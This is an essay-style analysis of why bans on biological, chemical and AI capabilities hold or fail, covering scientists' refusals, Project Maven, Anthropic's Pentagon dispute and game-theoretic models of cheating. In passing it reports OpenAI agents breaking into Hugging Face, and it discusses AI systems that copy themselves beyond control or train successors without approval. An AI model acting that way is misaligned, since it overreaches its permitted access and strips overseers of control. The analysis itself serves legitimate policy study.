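The Soviet Union had little trouble hiring thousands of scientists to work on biological weapons, despite having signed a treaty that banned them. Leitenberg and Zilinskas describe layers of cover stories. Junior staff were told that their institute served medicine or agriculture, and those who could see that this was untrue were told that the work was defence against enemy germs. Ken Alibek, who joined as a young army doctor, recalls in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that a security officer told him about the treaty but added that the Americans had signed it too and were lying.

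Biopreparat also offered better pay, housing and equipment than most Soviet laboratories could. The Soviet authorities had suppressed genetics until the mid-1960s, so military funding was often an ambitious biologist's quickest way into modern science. Vladimir Pasechnik got his own institute and a generous budget, and stayed for about fifteen years before becoming the programme's first defector.

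A norm could hardly have influenced these people. Those who believed the cover stories did not know there was anything to refuse, and those who knew the truth could use the supposed American programme as an excuse. An AI company could use the same excuse, because a manager could tell staff, without proof, that a rival was already building the forbidden system.

South Africa's Project Coast weakens the case for relying on professional ethics, because doctors ran it. Wouter Basson, a cardiologist, led the programme under the military's surgeon general. Recruits heard the official story that the work was for defence against chemical attack, and they got well-equipped laboratories. Schalk van Rensburg, a scientist at one of the programme's front companies, told the Truth and Reconciliation Commission about threats against staff who talked. In 2013 the country's medical council found Basson guilty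 of unprofessional conduct, but his legal challenges kept it from imposing a penalty for years, and he continued to practise.

The researcher W. Seth Carus, cited by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, counted 23 countries that had, or probably had, a biological weapons programme at some point since 1915. None of those programmes is known to have collapsed because scientists refused to join. The count would not include governments that dropped the idea because they expected refusals, but there is no well-documented example of that either.

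Joseph Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, is the best-known refusal in weapons science. Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team, joined because he feared that Germany would get the bomb first. He left after learning in late 1944 that Germany had given up its bomb program. Historians usually name him as the only scientist who quit the project on moral grounds. Security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving.

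In a 1985 essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Rotblat wrote that some of those who stayed on the Manhattan Project wanted to see whether the bomb would work, some thought it would shorten the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. His departure did not noticeably delay the bomb. He left without explaining why, so his colleagues could not follow his example or argue with it. Those who stayed had mostly joined to beat Germany, and very few of them reconsidered when Germany dropped out of the race.

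### Advice, pledges and codes

Matthew Meselson, who later investigated the Sverdlovsk outbreak, probably did more against biological weapons than any scientist who refused to make them. He spent the summer of 1963 at the American arms control agency and visited Fort Detrick, the army's germ laboratory, where an officer told him that germs were a cheap alternative to nuclear weapons. Meselson concluded that the United States should therefore give them up, because a country with nuclear weapons gains nothing by showing poorer countries a cheap way to kill on the same scale. By 1967 he and his colleagues had persuaded about 5,000 scientists to sign a petition asking President Johnson to stop using chemical weapons in Vietnam and review the country's policy.

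The petition did not persuade Johnson. Meselson had more success in 1969, when Henry Kissinger, whom he knew from Harvard, was advising Nixon and welcomed his papers on the subject. Nixon renounced biological weapons that November. Meselson's advice helped, but the military had already lost interest in the weapons. He also influenced policy as an expert with access to officials, not by withholding labour that the programme needed.

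Biologists tried collective refusal in the 1980s, when American spending on biological defence was rising. The Committee for Responsible Genetics, a group in Massachusetts, circulated a pledge not to knowingly take part in research that would further chemical or biological warfare. Hundreds signed, but most gave up nothing by doing so, because the United States had no known offensive programme. Because the pledge covered only knowing participation, it also did not bind anyone who believed a cover story, as much of the staff did at Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation.

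Physicists ran a larger campaign at about the same time against the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan for a shield against missiles. Several thousand academics, including a majority of the faculty at the leading physics departments, promised to refuse its money. The research went ahead in weapons laboratories and defence companies, which had plenty of staff and had never depended on those departments. The campaign probably helped to discredit the plan by showing Congress that many experts thought the shield would not work.

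Codes of conduct are meant to make refusal a professional duty. The Hague Ethical Guidelines of 2015 call on chemists to use their knowledge only for beneficial purposes. A group of chemists drafted them with the support of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines of 2021, from Tianjin University, Johns Hopkins University and a network of science academies, set out ten principles that institutions can build into their own codes. Both are voluntary and set no penalties.

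There is little evidence that such codes change conduct. Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill ran the most relevant experiment in 2018. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven short workplace dilemmas, and showed some of them the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society in computing. Those who saw the code made much the same choices as those who didn't. The dilemmas were hypothetical and participants only glanced at the code, so the result doesn't rule out an effect from years of training.

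Codes may do more by informing scientists, who cannot refuse to break a rule they have never heard of. When Brian Rappert and Malcolm Dando held seminars for working biologists in the 2000s, they found that most participants knew little about the Biological Weapons Convention. But Project Coast's doctors took part even though they knew their profession's ethics well. A code is likely to bind people only when a licensing body can end their careers, as an American anaesthetists' board threatened to do in 2010 to members who took part in executions. AI researchers need no licence, so no comparable body could bar them from working.

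### Google and Project Maven

AI staff won their clearest victory in 2018, when Google employees protested against the company's contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017 that used AI to analyse drone footage. Several thousand signed a letter to the chief executive saying that Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. In June the company said it would not renew the contract, and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

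Conditions favoured the protesters. Rival firms were eager to hire them, they could organise on Google's internal message boards, and the contract was small for Google. But the Pentagon had other suppliers, and Palantir, a data company willing to do the work, took it over. By November 2026 the US military and NATO's operational command were using Palantir's Maven system. Poland signed a five-year deal for it that month, worth about $300 million, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*.

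Google's restraint did not last either. In 2024 it dismissed dozens of employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. In February 2025 it revised its principles to remove the promise not to build weapons. The 2018 protest had kept Google out of one programme and led it to make that promise, which lasted less than seven years.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The largest refusal so far came from a whole company, Anthropic, led by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic supplied its model, Claude, to the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, under contracts that barred Claude's use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the department demanded access for all lawful purposes. On 26 February Amodei refused to drop either exception in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions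 with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026).

The department's argument has some force. Common Dreams reported its spokesman as saying that the Pentagon would not let any company dictate how it made operational decisions. Voters may reasonably prefer that their government, not a supplier, decide which lawful operations to carry out. Those who refuse are enforcing their own standard, which nobody has voted on. Refusal is easier to justify when it supports a ban that states have already agreed to.

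Trump ordered the federal government to stop working with Anthropic, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, and said this agreement also restricted surveillance and autonomous weapons. In March the defence department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which let the department bar contractors from using the company's products in military work.

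The two designations have fared differently in court:

| Designation | Ruling | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence procurement law (Title 10) | In August a California judge called it unlawful retaliation | A permanent injunction blocks it |
| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | On 25 September a Washington appeals court upheld it by two votes to one | In force, with a request for a rehearing pending |

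The California judge found that Anthropic posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The appeals court in Washington did not dispute that the company had acted without malice, but read the second law as not requiring malice, and one judge dissented on that point. On 18 November the government asked the full court not to rehear the case (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear it, because it had overturned three major rulings in the government's favour since 2018.

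Anthropic claimed that the government was punishing it for its public statements on AI safety. The appeals court's majority held that the order followed from the company's refusal of a contract term, not from those statements, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). If that ruling stands, a supplier may criticise a government's plans freely but can lose all its military business, including work through other contractors, for declining to take part in them.

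Anthropic has survived the penalty. It claims to have lost billions of dollars in business, yet on 19 November it listed on the Nasdaq and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). A company with many other customers can afford to lose a government's business, but a small supplier that depends on military contracts could not, and such a supplier is more likely to be asked for something forbidden.

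The Pentagon has kept using AI by changing suppliers again, as it did after Google withdrew. In September it said it had stopped using Anthropic's products and removed them from Palantir's Maven system.

### Letters and resignations

More than a thousand employees of competing AI companies signed a joint letter that appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could slow automated AI development. A copy of the list posted by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) shows 1,134 signatories on the first day. A copy of the site from the next day shows 1,171, and the programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324 in early August.

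None of the signatories promised to refuse anything. They did not call for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, and they wrote that each company was under pressure not to slow down alone. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, who have more power than anyone else to slow their own companies. OpenAI helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Staff therefore risked little by signing, but 267 of the first 1,134 signed anonymously. A pledge to stop work would presumably frighten more of them.

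The letter may still help with coordination. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the letter helped establish "common knowledge" that companies may need ways to coordinate. Researchers who know that a thousand colleagues share their worry have better reason to think others would join a refusal. But OpenAI and Anthropic alone employ nearly 10,000 people, so even if every signatory had worked at one of them, fewer than one in seven of their staff would have signed.

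The managers who signed also face a legal obstacle. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, competing companies that agree to slow down may break American antitrust law, which forbids rivals to agree to restrict output. American labour law protects employees' protests about pay and working conditions much more clearly than their protests about what the employer makes.

Organisers attract suspicion too. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, a hostile account from a conservative student publication, traces the letter to two non-profits that supported it, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, and to donors who worry about AI risk. These links don't make the signatories insincere, and a thousand people at competing companies could hardly have signed the same text unless someone organised it. But a government that wanted a forbidden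 project could point to similar links to dismiss people who refused to work on it as a faction.

AI staff have shown that they can act together. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and about 700 of some 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. Microsoft had offered them jobs, so the threat was credible, and Altman was back within days. The employees met every condition for a binding refusal, but they used their leverage to keep their leader and, very likely, to protect the value of their shares. No comparable proportion of any developer's staff has threatened to leave over a dangerous capability.

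Some people have resigned over safety. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling advanced AI, left in 2024, saying that safety had taken second place to products. He joined Anthropic, and his name is on the letter of July 2026. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware team, resigned in March 2026 over the company's agreement with the Pentagon. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic that September, before his shares had vested, warning that AI could kill everyone, NDTV reported. All three publicly explained why they left, which Rotblat could not do. But none of these departures is known to have stopped a project, and a researcher who moves to another frontier developer, as Leike did, still contributes to the race.

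### Who would replace the refusers

Money makes it easier to replace researchers who refuse. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some AI researchers packages worth more than $100 million. Pay that high reflects a scarcity of talent, which ought to give refusers leverage, but it also means an employer can keep raising its offer until somebody accepts. A stigma has to be very strong to make every qualified researcher refuse. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organization, recruited successfully with better flats and laboratory equipment.

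Many people who share the worry stay because they think careless people would take their places. The argument is sometimes sound. If a job will be filled anyway, a cautious person in it may catch a fault that another would miss, or learn things worth reporting. But the same reasoning would have justified joining Project Coast, apartheid South Africa's chemical and biological weapons program, and it gives no point at which anyone should leave. Staying also weakens the norm, because outsiders who see respected people doing the work conclude that it can't be disgraceful. The argument is more convincing from someone who has told colleagues in advance what would make them resign and who has real power over what the company does.

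Automation threatens the effectiveness of refusal more than pay or persuasion does, because it reduces the number of people a project needs. In the earlier example, eleven refusals among sixty qualified people stopped a project that needed fifty. If AI systems took over half the work, the project would need only twenty-five people, and stopping it would take thirty-six refusals.

Anthropic has published the most direct figures on how far AI research has been automated. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Humans still supervised that work. Anthropic measured this itself and used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure needs outside confirmation. The company may also be doing more research with the same people,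 so the figure doesn't mean it could do without a quarter of its researchers. Still, if the trend is roughly right, the share of work that reluctant staff could withhold is shrinking every month.

The people who remain may become harder to replace. If a few dozen senior researchers direct thousands of AI agents, a handful of refusals could seriously damage a project. But the employer would also have fewer people to win over, and could choose them for loyalty.

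AI systems can also decline work, because developers train them to turn down some requests. The Washington appeals court accepted, as part of the evidence against Anthropic, that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). But developers control what their models refuse, and a developer that had decided to build something forbidden would train its systems to help. The problem is worse for recursive self-improvement, because the forbidden capability would itself replace the people who might refuse to build it.

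## Why bans on development are weaker than bans on use

The governments that secretly broke the ban on possessing germ weapons mostly obeyed the older ban on using them in war. Iraq filled warheads with biological agents but left them in storage. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people to work on germ weapons, but nobody has shown that it ever fired one at an enemy. South Africa is a partial exception, because testimony linked its poisons to attacks on individual opponents. Fear of retaliation may explain much of this restraint, but the pattern suggests that a ban on making a weapon is harder to uphold than a ban on using it.

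An attack happens on a particular day, and its victims have good reason to publicise it. Development takes years, hurts nobody unless there is an accident, and consists of steps that a government can describe as defence or ordinary research.

A ban on use also lets each side keep the means to retaliate. A government with poison gas in storage can respond in kind if its enemy cheats, so it risks little by promising not to strike first. Under a ban on development, a government that has disarmed loses that protection and must worry about its rivals' cheating years before any attack, when cheating is hardest to see.

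The use of a weapon can be hard to recognize, especially when the weapon is a disease. In 1984 members of a religious commune in Oregon contaminated restaurant salad bars and made 751 people ill. Health officials blamed poor hygiene among food handlers, and the attack came to light only a year later, when the commune's leader accused his own deputies. A gas attack is harder to mistake for a natural event, and most of the evidence for a strong norm against use comes from gas.

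### What governments kept under the Geneva Protocol

Britain raised the question of poison gas at the League of Nations in 1920. The League's military advisers called gas attacks on civilians "barbarous and inexcusable", but said that limits on peacetime production would not stop anyone from using gas in war and that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question (Zanders 2026, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*).

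The 1925 conference that produced the Protocol had met to regulate the arms trade, and the American delegation proposed a ban on exporting poison gas. Arms Control Law's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015) recounts that the experts the delegates consulted thought this hopeless. Nearly all the chemicals used in war were also in everyday industrial use, and a professor from New York said that factories could switch to war production "almost overnight". An export ban would also have left countries without a chemical industry vulnerable to those that had one. So the delegates chose to ban use instead, which did not require them to decide which chemicals were suspicious.

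The Geneva Protocol's ban on gas was a contract, in which members promised to be bound only "as between themselves". Zanders explains that a member could answer a gas attack with gas, and had no obligations under the Protocol to colonies, rebel armies or states that had not joined. Many governments spelled this out in reservations when they joined. A typical reservation said that the Protocol would cease to bind the government towards any state whose forces, or whose allies' forces, broke it.

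A government needed chemical weapons to exercise the right it had reserved to retaliate in kind. According to Arms Control Law, the share of independent states with an offensive chemical programme peaked just before the Second World War. After the Chemical Weapons Convention banned possession in 1997, its members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agent, more than nine-tenths of it Russian or American. Both countries belonged to the Geneva Protocol, which did not prohibit owning the stocks.

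Most members of the Geneva Protocol have since withdrawn their reservations, which made little sense once other treaties had banned the weapons themselves. But withdrawals stalled after 2002. Russia, Iran and three other states complained about this in OPCW's *The Geneva Protocol of 1925* (2013), a paper for a conference on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Some members of that convention were still claiming a right to retaliate with weapons they had promised never to own.

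### Where defence ends

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention lets a state keep germs for protective purposes. Its separate ban on weapons and delivery equipment designed to use germs for hostile purposes contains no such exception. That difference became important in September 2001, when the *New York Times* described three secret American projects. The Pentagon had built a small germ production plant to see whether terrorists could build one. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. The Pentagon also planned to reproduce a modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described.

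The bomblet was the hardest project to defend. Some officials thought that building it broke the treaty, because a bomblet is a delivery device whatever its owner wants to learn from it. Others replied that the CIA had made the copy to measure a threat, not to attack anyone, and that it lacked parts that a working bomb would need. Both readings fit the words of Article I, and the treaty has no body that could decide between them. The government had also left the projects out of its yearly declarations to other members, so it could hardly expect them to accept its stated motives.

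American spending on biological defence rose steeply after the anthrax letters of 2001, and the government planned a new centre at Fort Detrick to study weapons an enemy might make. James Leonard, who had negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention for the United States, argued with two colleagues that some of the planned work could cross the line into development. His objection is harder to dismiss as hostile propaganda than Russia's later charges about Ukraine.

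Better tools may widen the disputed area between defensive research and weapons development. Borkar, Kumar and Connors (2025) argue in *Redefining Biological Weapons*, an essay for a biosecurity competition, that the tools needed to defend against a germ designed with AI are the same ones that could create it. They offer little evidence, but the same reasoning already led the American projects to copy a weapon in order to understand it.

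In 1921 Lord Robert Cecil, a British politician who helped to found the League of Nations, wanted scientists to publish all their research on war gases because he thought shared knowledge would make the weapons impracticable. His idea would have avoided judging motives, since outsiders can check whether a laboratory publishes much more easily than why it does the work. But publication also teaches attackers. That risk may have been tolerable for gas, since soldiers could carry masks, but it is much more serious for engineered germs or the methods behind a dangerous AI model.

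### Which technologies states have managed to limit

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, compared 24 military technologies on two scales to find out why states can agree to limit some and not others. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military work from civilian work. It depends on a technology's physical features, how it is made, how armies deploy it, and how quickly a civilian version can become a military one. Integration is how widely the technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy.

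When the military and civilian versions of a technology look alike, inspectors need closer access to catch cheating. When the technology is widespread, close access exposes many secrets that have nothing to do with the treaty. States can usually cope with one of these problems. Where both are severe, Vaynman and Volpe find a "dead zone" in which almost every attempt at arms control has failed.

Rockets show how much it can matter whether military technology can be told apart from civilian technology. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, partly because the Soviet Union launched satellites and warheads with the same boosters from the same sites. By the early 1970s its missiles sat in silos that looked nothing like a space centre, and the United States stopped asking for inspections.

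The table applies the two scales to the cases that matter here, with battleships for comparison.

| Technology | Can outsiders tell forbidden work from permitted work? | How widely has it spread? | What states agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships | Easily | Ships are everywhere | Limits in 1922 and 1930, without inspectors |
| Nuclear material | With difficulty | Few uses, isolated sites | Ban on new nuclear-armed states, with inspections |
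| Chemicals | With difficulty | Narrow in armies, wide in industry | Ban, with inspections that protect trade secrets |
| Biological agents | With great difficulty | Wide since the 1950s | Ban, without inspectors |
| General AI models | With great difficulty | Wide and growing | No ban |

A limit on making weapons can work without inspectors if outsiders can see the weapons being made, as with battleships. This suggests that bans on development are weaker than bans on use largely because development is harder to see.

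The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe count it in favour of their theory because it cannot be verified. This is a little generous, since the absence of a treaty would also have fitted the theory. Their dead zone contains only five technologies, including motor vehicles. The convention is better evidence that states will sign an unverifiable ban on something they do not much want. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone too, but the governments concerned want that technology badly.

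In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) mathematically model the conflict between detection and secrecy. Inspections must be close enough to deter cheating without teaching the inspecting side how to defeat its host. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspections must catch at least 60 percent of violations to deter cheating. If the host can safely allow inspections that catch up to 80 percent, the two sides can agree on any level between 60 and 80. If it can safely allow only 40 percent, there is no deal, even though both sides would be better off with one.

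In the early 1930s Britain resisted inspections partly because its own stocks of war material were so low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". In the 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile facilities anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept the same terms at home. In 1987 the two countries settled for narrower inspections, which used a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

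In the model, if inspections revealed no other secrets, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because enough access would make detection certain. The assumption that enough access makes detection certain fits missiles better than biological weapons. Inspectors with full access to the CIA's project could have examined the bomblet and still not known whether it was lawful.

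A ban on use mostly avoids the trade-off between verification and secrecy, because victims can detect violations and no state has to open its laboratories to inspectors. This is probably the main reason the delegates who negotiated the 1925 Geneva Protocol could agree on such a ban in a few weeks.

General AI models do badly on both scales because the permitted model and the forbidden one may be the same file, and a thorough inspection would expose the developer's most valuable property. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) compare five security agreements in *Governing dual-use technologies* and expect nations to accept more openness about AI the more danger they perceive. If so, nations may not reach an agreement until a frightening event occurs.

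Some stages of AI work are easier to see than others, though. Coe and Vaynman point out that making nuclear material takes a few large, slow plants, while turning it into a bomb is a small job that a state could do at many military bases. Likewise, training the largest AI models takes enormous data centres, but a small team can adapt a finished model to a harmful task almost anywhere.

### Lines that a developer can cross by accident

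People make germ weapons only on purpose, but the developer of a general AI model may create a dangerous ability unintentionally. Researchers disagree about how well developers can foresee such abilities.

Jason Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that language models scored near chance on some tasks until they reached a certain size, then improved abruptly. Small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could hardly add three-digit numbers, while larger ones could. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of these jumps came from the scoring method. Scores leap suddenly when a test accepts only perfect answers, but rise steadily when it gives credit for each correct digit.

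If Schaeffer and his colleagues are right, a careful developer can often see a dangerous ability coming, so "we didn't know" is a weaker excuse than it sounds. But many harmful tasks resemble the strict test, because they succeed only if every step does. A model that gets each of ten steps right 80 percent of the time completes the whole task about 11 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, that rises to about 60 percent. Modest, predictable progress on the steps can therefore make a model much more dangerous.

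Testing finds only the capabilities that testers know how to bring out. Tom Davidson and colleagues (2023) reviewed ways of improving a finished model, such as giving it tools or better prompts. Most of these raised its scores on relevant tests by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. A model could therefore be well below a capability limit when its developer releases it and above the limit a year later because of something a customer built around it.

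A ban on abilities is hard to support with stigma because people usually save their contempt for those who meant harm or did not care, and a developer surprised by what its model can do may be guilty of neither. Outsiders also cannot easily tell real surprise from a cover story. If the ability itself is shameful, a company has a reason not to look for it, because any test result could become evidence against the company.

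Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention offers a partial solution. It forbids members to "retain" prohibited agents as well as to develop them, so a laboratory that discovers a forbidden stock in its freezer commits an offence by keeping it. A rule for AI could likewise excuse a developer for discovering a dangerous capability but prohibit it from continuing to train the model, hiding the result or refusing to test at all. The offence would then depend on intent again. However, a company would have to give up a model that had been very expensive to build and might be very profitable.

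### Lines that a developer chooses to cross

Some proposed limits apply to deliberate acts rather than to abilities that might appear unexpectedly. To start an enormous training run, someone has to approve the budget, reserve the computers and give the order on a known date, so a ban on runs above a set size is closer to a ban on use. The European Union's AI Act already sets a training threshold of 10^25 arithmetic operations, but crossing it brings extra duties rather than a prohibition.

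The near-halt in nuclear testing is an encouraging precedent. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has never entered into force, yet after India and Pakistan tested in 1998, only North Korea tested openly through the end of 2025. Testing is part of development, but a test happens at a definite moment, and instruments in other countries can detect the shock. The United States has accused Russia and China of secret tests, but only of very small ones, which are the hardest to detect.

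A training run is a definite event, like the use of a weapon, but it doesn't cause the same shock. Outsiders may see the data centre, but not what it is computing. A limit on the size of training runs is also only an indirect measure of danger. Better methods let developers get the same ability from less computation, so regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, and it is hard to imagine the public reacting to a breach of it with the revulsion it felt at poison gas.

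Letting AI systems improve themselves is also a choice, but a company can make it gradually, so a rule would need to pick out one decision, such as allowing a system to start training its successor without a person's approval. Staff would know whether their company had done that, and one of them could report it without having to prove intent. Outsiders would not see it, so the rule would still depend on an insider reporting it.

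Vaynman and Volpe suggest that for technologies like AI, states should govern behaviour rather than capabilities. They admit that a state could then respond only after the damage was done, but think this may be tolerable. It probably is for many uses of AI, such as a cyberattack on a hospital, since the victim can recover and others can punish the attacker. The approach is poorly suited to a system that might copy itself beyond anyone's control, because its developer might be unable to stop it after the first violation. The 1925 Geneva Protocol could ban only the use of gas because gas did nothing until a soldier released it.

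## Why commercial value weakens a ban

The Biological Weapons Convention is hard to monitor, but it cost businesses almost nothing. No company had a lawful trade in weaponised anthrax, and the general purpose criterion let vaccine makers carry on. Drug companies lobbied during the protocol talks of the 1990s, but they opposed inspections of their factories, not the ban itself. A ban on dangerous AI capabilities would meet much better-funded opposition, because the capabilities that worry AI experts overlap with the ones customers pay for.

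### What the leading developers earn

Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $4.59 billion in 2025 (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, 2026) and reached $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026 (Financial Express, *Anthropic revised S-1*, 2026, drawing on the company's amended share prospectus). Ignoring inflation, that nine-month revenue nearly matches the estimated cost of the entire Soviet germ-weapons programme over sixty years.

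OpenAI is still private, and its figures come from press reports. It is aiming for $35 billion of revenue in 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited in cash.ch's *Presse* (2026). The Information, citing people familiar with OpenAI's finances, reported that the company would use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and expected revenue of $105 billion in 2027, as cited in CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). Its latest reported valuation is $1.25 trillion, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026).

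| Figure | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic revenue, 2025 | $4.59 billion | Yearly accounts in a prospectus, which an auditor must check |
| Anthropic revenue, January to September 2026 | $33.24 billion | Interim accounts, normally unaudited |
| Anthropic market value, early December 2026 | About $1.5 trillion | Share price |
| OpenAI revenue, 2026 | $35 billion | Company target, press report |
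| OpenAI cash use, 2026 | $45 billion | Projection from unnamed sources |
| OpenAI valuation, November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | Private funding round, press report |

Both companies have also spent heavily on the assumption that growth will continue. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. That is about thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. A rule that slowed the company's growth could therefore leave it unable to pay for computers it has already ordered.

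These totals don't measure the value of any forbidden capability. A ban on models that help amateurs make biological weapons would leave nearly all the revenue intact. But a ban on AI systems that carry out AI research would affect how both companies expect to develop their next products, and a ban on AI capable of skilled cyberattacks would restrict capabilities close to those they already sell.

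### The same skill on both sides of the line

A business that asks an AI agent to repair its software needs the agent to read a lot of unfamiliar code, find the fault, write a small program that triggers it, and keep trying until the repair works. Someone planning a break-in needs an agent that can do all of this except the repair. Some legitimate customers also want agents that can break in, because companies pay security testers to attack their systems before criminals do.

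Developers train their models to refuse requests that look criminal, but a request to find the weak points in a program often looks the same whether or not the person making it owns the program. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that Anthropic estimated 5 to 7 percent of its revenue this year came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. That percentage of its revenue for the first nine months would be roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Many of these violations may have had nothing to do with hacking, but Anthropic earned the money before it knew about them.

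A ban could try to permit ordinary programming and forbid only the ability to carry out a whole attack without human help. But that ability depends on working through a long task, recovering from mistakes and trying another approach, the same skills that make a coding agent worth paying for. A developer that wanted to stay well below the banned level would have to sell a less capable coding agent.

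A ban would be a little easier to sustain in biology. *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, a policy report from Harvard's Belfer Center, notes that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2012. Drug companies therefore have good reason to buy AI that makes discovery cheaper. The report also warns that language models can help inexperienced people interpret laboratory methods and fix failed experiments, replacing some of the know-how that used to take decades to acquire. But drug companies are identifiable customers, so a developer could give them a specialised model and withhold the riskiest help from everyone else without losing much revenue.

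The Belfer Center's remedies, such as licensed auditors and compulsory screening of DNA orders, aim to control who uses a dangerous capability while leaving it in existence. Its report also rejects giving up the American technological lead for the sake of caution.

No customers seem to want uncontrolled self-replication, but businesses do want agents with its component skills. Renting a server, installing software, copying files and restarting a crashed program are routine work for a systems administrator. A developer might build most of a self-copying system from features that customers requested, without ever intending to build one.

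### What a larger prize does to the model

In the earlier model, cheating yields a net gain when hV − K − pS is above zero, so a penalty of (hV − K)/p removes the gain. The table uses the same invented values as before (a cost of hiding K of 10, a chance of exposure p of 0.3 and a penalty S of 50) and varies the size of the prize.

| Value if held openly (V) | Share surviving secrecy (h) | Gain from cheating | Penalty needed to deter |
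|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | −5 | About 33 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 175 | About 633 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 575 | About 1,967 |

Suppose hiding a violation costs half of what the capability is worth. If the capability becomes ten times as valuable and the cost of hiding stays the same, the penalty needed to deter a violation rises nineteenfold, because that cost now offsets only a twentieth of the value.

Better detection would not solve this by itself. With V at 1,000 and h at 0.2, a developer that was certain to be caught would still gain 140 after paying a penalty of 50. The penalty would have to be much larger, or exposure would have to force the developer to give up the capability.

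Limited liability also limits how much a fine can deter a company. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, so a fine larger than the company's worth adds no deterrent. That limit is high for Anthropic but might be close to zero for a small start-up. Prison for the people in charge, or a ban on their working in the industry, would avoid it.

A dangerous capability's commercial value weakens a ban only if a company can profit from the capability in secret. It can do so by using the capability internally or by selling it inside a permitted product. For example, a coding model that could also conduct an entire cyberattack would be better at ordinary programming, and customers would pay for the improvement without knowing or asking what else the model could do.

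### When each company expects a rival to go ahead

The model so far gives a company that keeps the ban a payoff of zero. Competition makes that too generous, because a company that holds back while a rival goes ahead loses customers, staff and investment. Suppose that q is the chance that a rival is secretly proceeding and L is what the company loses if it alone has held back. Keeping the ban is then worth −qL, and cheating is the better choice when

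hV − K − pS > −qL

If V is 100, cheating yields −5 and L is 40, the company does better by cheating once it thinks the chance of a cheating rival is above one in eight. This holds even if it has only a suspicion about its rival and does not want the capability for its own sake. The formula leaves out that a capability usually earns less when a rival has it too, which would make cheating somewhat less attractive.

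When V is 100, a company that trusts its rivals keeps the ban, because cheating gains it nothing. Game theorists call this an assurance problem, and reassurance can solve it. When V is 1,000, the company gains 175 by cheating even if it is certain that every rival will keep the ban, so trust is no longer enough. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does best by cheating whatever the others do, although all may be worse off when everyone cheats.

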